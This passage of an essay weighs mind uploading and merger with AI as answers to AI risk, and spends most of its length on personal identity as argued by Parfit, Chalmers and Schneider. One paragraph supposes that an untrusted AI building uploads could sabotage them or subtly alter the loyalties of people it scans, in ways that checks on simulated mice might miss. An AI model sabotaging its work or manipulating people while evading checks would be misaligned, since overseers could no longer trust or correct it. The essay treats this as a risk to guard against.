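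This worry is weaker than it was, because AI has advanced this far without detailed brain maps. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring powerful AI forward by only about a day. But if AI doesn't need this research, it has also beaten uploads, which were supposed to come first. The most famous simulated fly can't remember anything, while AI already supplies the main ideas for some new mathematics.

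#### Could AI finish the job?

The best reply to the timing problem is that advanced AI could itself finish developing the technology. It could trace neurons almost for free, plan experiments and find better ways to simulate cells. But the physical work would still take time. Neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature, and preparing a brain for scanning takes several weeks. Researchers would also want to upload at least one mouse, and perhaps some monkeys, before they destroyed a human brain.

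Scanning a human brain would be a large industrial project. One memo estimates that expansion microscopy, with faster optics than it has today, would occupy 16,000 microscopes for a year and cost about $4 billion. Electron microscopy would take about 190,000 machine-years and cost something like $100 billion. According to the memo, AI could produce the first human upload in about six months if everything goes well, but more than a year is more likely.

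Somebody would have to keep the AI safe during that year. As with an AI that designed brain implants, people who could trust it to work unsupervised would have little need for the result. If they couldn't trust it, it might sabotage the uploads or alter the people it scanned. Researchers could use the AI without fully trusting it by limiting it to laboratory work and comparing its simulated mice with living ones. But if the AI could subtly alter a person's loyalties, tests on mice might not reveal it.

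#### Is it worth speeding up?

In 1994, Hanson argued for faster work on uploading because an earlier start would make the transition more gradual and more equal, a reason unrelated to AI safety. If uploading came later, he reasoned, better computers could let the first few uploads run very fast and make enormous numbers of copies of themselves before anyone else caught up.

Speeding up work on uploading today looks useful for reducing AI risk mainly if the world pauses AI development. The memo gives a deliberately crude calculation for that case. Suppose AI could complete uploads 12 months into a pause, and spending $100 million beforehand would bring this forward by 0.3 months, or about nine days. The spending matters only if the pause would otherwise have collapsed during those nine days. If the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the probability of this is about 0.3h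 × e^(−12h), which peaks at about 0.9 per cent when h is one in 12.

The author considers 0.3 per cent more realistic, then assumes a 1 per cent chance that the world agrees to a pause in which uploads are useful, and a ten-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in existential risk of about three in a million for $100 million.

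The result depends heavily on the 1 per cent chance of a useful pause, which is a guess. If the chance were ten times as high, the benefit would be ten times as large. Altman and Brockman's November 2026 proposal for limits on superintelligence falls well short of a pause, but it makes one somewhat easier to imagine. The estimate also leaves out the medical and scientific value of the research, and any use for uploads once AI is safe. For example, uploads might take part in a slow deliberation about what humanity should do with its future, which they could do even if they arrived after AI.

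## Would the beings that result count as humanity surviving?

People who merged slowly with machines would probably survive as individuals if the machinery could support consciousness. Scanning and copying a brain is a much more doubtful way to survive. Whether humanity would survive depends on what counts as humanity, and people disagree about that. Supporters of merger and uploading hope to save people from losing their place to AI, but a procedure that killed everyone who went through it, or left only machines that felt nothing, would cause that loss.

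### What has to last for a person to survive

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes two meanings of "the same": being exactly alike and being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is still that ball. People who hope to survive a procedure want someone alive afterwards to be them, however changed, and would not be satisfied with an exact replica who was somebody else.

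On the biological view, a person is a living body or brain and lasts only as long as it does. On the psychological view, a person lasts as long as later mental states grow out of earlier ones in the right way, through memory, intention and character. Philosophers test these views with an imaginary teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body on Earth, records the state of every cell and builds a perfect copy on Mars. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, of whom 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death. Supporters of the psychological view favoured survival by 67 per cent to 22, and supporters of the biological view favoured death by 70 to 12. In 2020, 54 per cent of philosophers who answered a question about uploading itself called it death, and just over a quarter called it survival.

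Parfit thinks that such questions sometimes have no answer. He imagines operations that replace 30, 50 or 70 per cent of his cells with exact duplicates. If the answer always had to be yes or no, there would be a point at which replacing a few more cells made the difference between waking up and dying. Nobody could find out where that point was, because whoever woke up would remember Parfit's life and believe he was Parfit. He concludes that once we know what the surgeons replaced and how the resulting mind relates to the earlier one, there is nothing left to discover. We only have to decide what to call the result, as we would with an audio system after its owner had replaced half the components.

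Parfit holds that psychological continuity is mostly what matters in survival, whether or not it amounts to identity. He also considers a case in which he stays on Earth and will die of a heart attack within days, while his replica can expect to live another forty years. He argues that this prospect is much less bad than ordinary death. Many people can't accept that, because the replica feels nothing when the man on Earth pinches himself, and the man on Earth will still die.

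### Slow replacement and sudden copying

Chalmers gives two opposing arguments about whether an imaginary man called Dave would survive uploading. In one, a machine scans Dave without harming him and runs an upload of him. It seems natural to say that the man in Dave's body is still Dave and keeps his possessions and friends. If the upload isn't Dave while the original lives, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn the upload into him.

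Suppose instead that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old cells did. It would be odd to say that any one month's change killed him. So he should still be Dave after 100 months, when nothing biological is left of his brain. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive slow replacement, especially if they stay conscious throughout. He leans towards thinking that they could survive destructive copying too, but he would hesitate to try it.

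In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber defends this difference in attitude against Wiley and Koene, who think that a person must survive both procedures or neither. They imagine replacing neurons at ever higher speeds. At 1,000 neurons a second, replacing the whole brain would take about 1,000 days. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, which hardly differs from building a copy. They conclude that speed can't matter, because no particular speed seems fatal.

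Weber answers that the speed of replacement matters for ordinary things. A car that gets new parts over the years is still the same car, but if a mechanic throws out every part and builds the same model from new ones, the owner gets a different car. Weber argues that this is because a lasting object causes its own later states. During slow replacement, most of the brain remains to carry the person's memories and habits forward while each new part settles in. After a sudden swap, the new brain's state comes from scan data.

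This is a good reason to prefer the slow method, though it leaves open how slow the replacement must be, because causation of this kind comes in degrees. It also counts against the uploading method that researchers are closest to, which starts by slicing up a dead brain. Nobody has built the devices that slow replacement would need.

### Could merging with AI end the person?

According to Futurism, Schneider has written that merging with AI could amount to "suicide for the human mind". *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) imagines a clinic in 2045 that offers a package called Merge, which gradually moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If a person is essentially a brain, the procedure kills the customer. Even if a person is instead a set of memories and traits, enough enhancement could make the result a different person.

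Ray Kurzweil is the best-known of the transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes every millisecond, but the pattern can last for years, so he thinks a person could also survive a change of material.

In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book, Schneider replies with a story from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays to move his mind into an android. After the scan he is horrified to find himself still in the scanning tube and dying, while an android with his memories begins the life he had paid for. If sharing a pattern were enough, both would be Jake. Schneider suggests that survival also requires an unbroken path through space and time, which the man in the tube has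 and the android lacks.

Schneider's argument is convincing about copying but much weaker against merger. If surgeons replaced a brain slowly and in place, the person would follow an unbroken path and so meet the requirement she adds. An implant that only added to the brain would meet it even more easily. According to The Next Web (2019), she accepts that a few chips would do no great harm, and says that any cut-off, whether at 15 or 75 per cent of the brain, seems arbitrary. The difficulty of setting a cut-off is as much a problem for people who think merger kills as for people who think it doesn't.

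Her worry about enhancement is harder to answer. Parfit describes another range of operations, in which the new cells are also less and less like his own. At one end nothing changes, and at the other the surgeons destroy him and make a replica of Greta Garbo, which is plainly not Parfit. Chalmers thinks people could survive even a complete overhaul of their minds if each stage were reasonably continuous with the one before. But enough such stages could produce a mind with as little in common with the original as the replica has with Parfit.

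Growing up changes a person greatly, and nobody considers it death, but an adult still has a human range of abilities and concerns. People who wanted to keep up with superintelligence would have to change far more. The mergers that most clearly preserve a person would therefore do little to help them match AI, and a merger that did make them a match might not preserve much of who they were.

### One patient in three stages

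One case shows how the views differ. Rosa has a fatal illness that has not yet reached her brain. Surgeons move the functions of the left half of her brain to hardware, piece by piece, while she is awake. Some months later they do the same with the right half, and her body dies. The hospital then starts a second copy from a file it saved on the day of the last operation.

| Stage | If Rosa is a living organism | If Rosa is a continuing mind |
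|---|---|---|
| Half her brain's functions move to hardware | Alive, like people who have lost half their brain | Alive |
| The other half follows and her body dies | Dead | Alive, on hardware |
| A second copy starts | Still dead | Disputed, because two minds now remember being her |

The copies can't both be Rosa, because then they would be the same person, and the hospital could not delete one while the other lived. Some philosophers would pick the upload most closely related to her, the one that has been running all along. But if that upload had crashed before the second one started, the second would have been the closest, and therefore Rosa. It seems strange that whether a person is alive could depend on what happens in another computer. Weber's account avoids this, because only the upload that took over from her living brain has the right causal history.

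Others think that copying loses something, but not everything. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, distinguishes a type, such as a novel, from its tokens, such as the novel's printed copies. He argues that uploading loses the token but preserves the type, and that this may be an acceptable loss. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, thinks that uploading is possible only if a mind is abstract, in which case Rosa could have many instances, just as a book can have many copies. Most people would find that hard to believe of themselves. Turner and Schneider point out that programs, being abstract, exist at no time or place, whereas people act in the world and live through time. A defender of uploading could reply that a program running on a particular computer does both.

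Carboncopies, an organisation that supports research on brain emulation, questions people's tendency to side with the original when an original and an upload disagree about whether the procedure worked, since both are equally convinced. This is a fair objection to using either one's conviction as evidence, but it doesn't affect Schneider's argument, which depends on the path each has followed and not on what each believes.

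Extra minds could also appear without anybody wanting a copy. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* discusses a proposal by the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe. Surgeons would cut the connection between the two halves of the brain and link each half to an artificial one through electrodes. Once each pair had merged, the surgeons would join the two artificial halves. This would leave three conscious beings: the two natural halves, still separate, and the new artificial whole. The institute compares this to an early embryo splitting into identical twins, which happens to roughly one in 200. Its answer to whether the embryo survives the split is "Maybe. Yes, and also no", and it suggests asking instead whether what mattered to the patient has lasted.

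That is close to Parfit's answer, and it may be enough for a dying patient. It won't settle which copy owns Rosa's house or is married to her husband. It also makes survivors hard to count, since a million copies of Rosa would be a million minds but save only one of the people alive before.

### Could an upload feel nothing?

Parfit doesn't think questions about consciousness can be empty in the way questions about identity can. If an unfamiliar creature wriggles after an injury, it is either in pain or not, however we choose to describe it. Likewise, an upload might describe its childhood and plead for its life while feeling nothing. If so, the person has lost everything that made survival worth having, whichever theory of identity is right.

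Some philosophers hold that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the material. Chalmers argues for functionalism with the slow replacement of Dave's brain:

1. Each new circuit does exactly what the old cells did, so Dave behaves as before and still says that he is conscious.
2. If he lost consciousness along the way, it would have to vanish suddenly or fade.
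3. It is very unlikely that replacing a single neuron could switch it off.
4. If it faded, Dave might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. He would be conscious but deeply out of touch with his own experience.
5. Both possibilities are hard to believe, so his consciousness most likely lasts throughout, and a complete upload would have it too.

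Chalmers grants that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. He thinks consciousness is different because it depends only on a system's organisation. His argument is persuasive about perfect duplicates, but any early upload would be missing a lot of detail, and the argument doesn't show how much error an upload could contain and still be conscious.

Schneider would rather find out by experiment. When surgeons replace tissue with chips in parts of the brain that support consciousness, patients could report whether they had lost any of their experience. Reports of a loss would be good evidence that that kind of chip was unsuitable. Reports of no loss would be weaker evidence that it was suitable, because a chip that reproduced all the effects of the old tissue would lead to the same reports whether or not the patient still felt anything.

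If chips can't support consciousness, people could still use them for other functions. But Schneider told Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* that this might limit how far people could enhance their intelligence. AI would have no such limit. People would then have to choose between staying conscious and keeping up with AI, and the most capable beings on Earth might not be conscious.

### Extinction or survival?

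Torres thinks the merge that Altman hopes for would end humanity even if it worked. Uploads would have no bodies and never age, and they could swap memories and personality traits so easily that separate people would dissolve into a hive mind. Torres therefore calls them a new species, which few people would be allowed to join. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* concludes that if becoming digital is the only alternative to extinction, humanity goes extinct either way. The essay calls support for such a merge "pro-extinctionism", the view that some kind of posthuman should replace humanity.

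This objection applies to uploading much more than to implants. A woman with electrodes in her cortex still belongs to *Homo sapiens*, and so will her children. Even if uploads were a new species, humanity would survive alongside them unless everyone uploaded or those who didn't upload died out.

If a person can last while all their material changes, as in Kurzweil's comparison with the stream, perhaps humanity can too. Kurzweil predicted in 1999, according to a critic in The New Atlantis, that people would choose to merge with technology and that hardly any of our kind would be left by 2100. He meant this as good news. Turner and Schneider describe a wider transhumanist belief that our species is still in an early phase and that technology will take it further. Our distant ancestors were not *Homo sapiens* either, and few people think of their gradual change into us as a catastrophe. But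 that change took an enormous number of generations, so no one had to give up a body or a way of life for it.

A third view is that our successors need not be continuous with us, as long as they are conscious and live well. Schneider notes that people who think the self is an illusion might still value adding more intelligent and more richly conscious beings to the universe, and might want such a being as a successor. Parents can love an adopted child as their heir, so caring about who comes next evidently doesn't require shared biology.

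If worthy successors are enough, an AI with no human ancestors could do as well as an upload, and merger and uploading lose much of their point. The view is also only about the result, but no one would have the right to replace people who wanted to go on living, even with a happier population, just as it would be monstrous to replace the people of one country with more cheerful ones.

An example shows why the two sides misunderstand each other. Suppose that 1 billion of today's 8 billion people upload, and the other 7 billion live out their lives but have no children. Each upload makes 99 copies. About a century later, there are 100 billion digital minds and no biological humans.

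| What someone counts | What is left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Living members of *Homo sapiens* | None | Extinction |
| People from before the change, on the biological view | None | Everyone has died |
| People from before the change, on the psychological view | At most 1 billion | One person in eight has survived |
| Minds that carry on human memories and culture | 100 billion | Humanity has grown |
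| Good lives, whoever lives them | Up to 100 billion, if they are conscious | Possibly a great success |

Torres and Kurzweil could agree about every event in this history and still disagree about whether humanity had survived it. Parfit's approach to persons helps here too, because it focuses on the facts behind the word "survived". It matters whether the 7 billion chose to have no children or could not afford any, and how varied the digital minds are. If most were copies of a few hundred people, as in Hanson's world of uploads, 100 billion minds could preserve very little of what humanity had been.

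### People who decline

Merger eliminates the separate, more capable party only if everyone merges. If only some people do, the division between people and AI becomes a division between merged people and the rest. A Truthdig essay predicts that those who declined to merge would be enslaved and then die out, and attributes this prediction to Altman. But the 2016 remark it quotes is about a future without a merge, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us", and doesn't address how merged people would treat the others.

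Unmerged people would at least have friends and relatives among their more powerful neighbours, though the affection between them might not last through centuries of enhancement and copying. They would still need much the same protections as people living beside an independent AI, including property and political rights that did not depend on the value of their work.

Transhumanists have always stressed that enhancement should be optional. Turner and Schneider describe two ways it might not be. Schools, governments or employers could require implants, and might use them to track people. Or only the rich could afford enhancement, which would leave everyone else without a real choice. Both could happen in the same society, with basic implants compulsory for workers and the best ones affordable only to the wealthy. Even without compulsion, a parent might find it hard to refuse an implant for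 a child whose classmates all had one.

Turner and Schneider want a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration to make sellers tell customers about the dispute over personal identity, as drug companies disclose medical risks. Customers might also see a counsellor, as many patients do before a genetic test. Schneider adds in *The Future of the Mind* (2019) that AI companies should not be the ones to settle such questions, and compares relying on their ethics boards to letting a fox guard the henhouse.

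Disclosure would help, but customers could learn little from those who had gone first, because all of them would say the procedure had worked, whether they were the original person or a replica with the same memories. Chalmers expects most people to accept uploading once they see friends and relatives behaving normally after partial replacement. He may well be right, but they would then be much more confident than the evidence justified.

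Slow replacement is the safest method for the person, but it also makes consent harder to establish. Schneider describes someone who adds a chip to improve working memory, years later adds another to connect to the internet, and then keeps adding more enhancements. Each is easy to accept, and the person never decides to stop being biological. A law could require a pause and a fresh decision at set points, perhaps after each tenth of the brain is replaced. The choice of points would be arbitrary, but laws already set arbitrary thresholds, such as the voting age.
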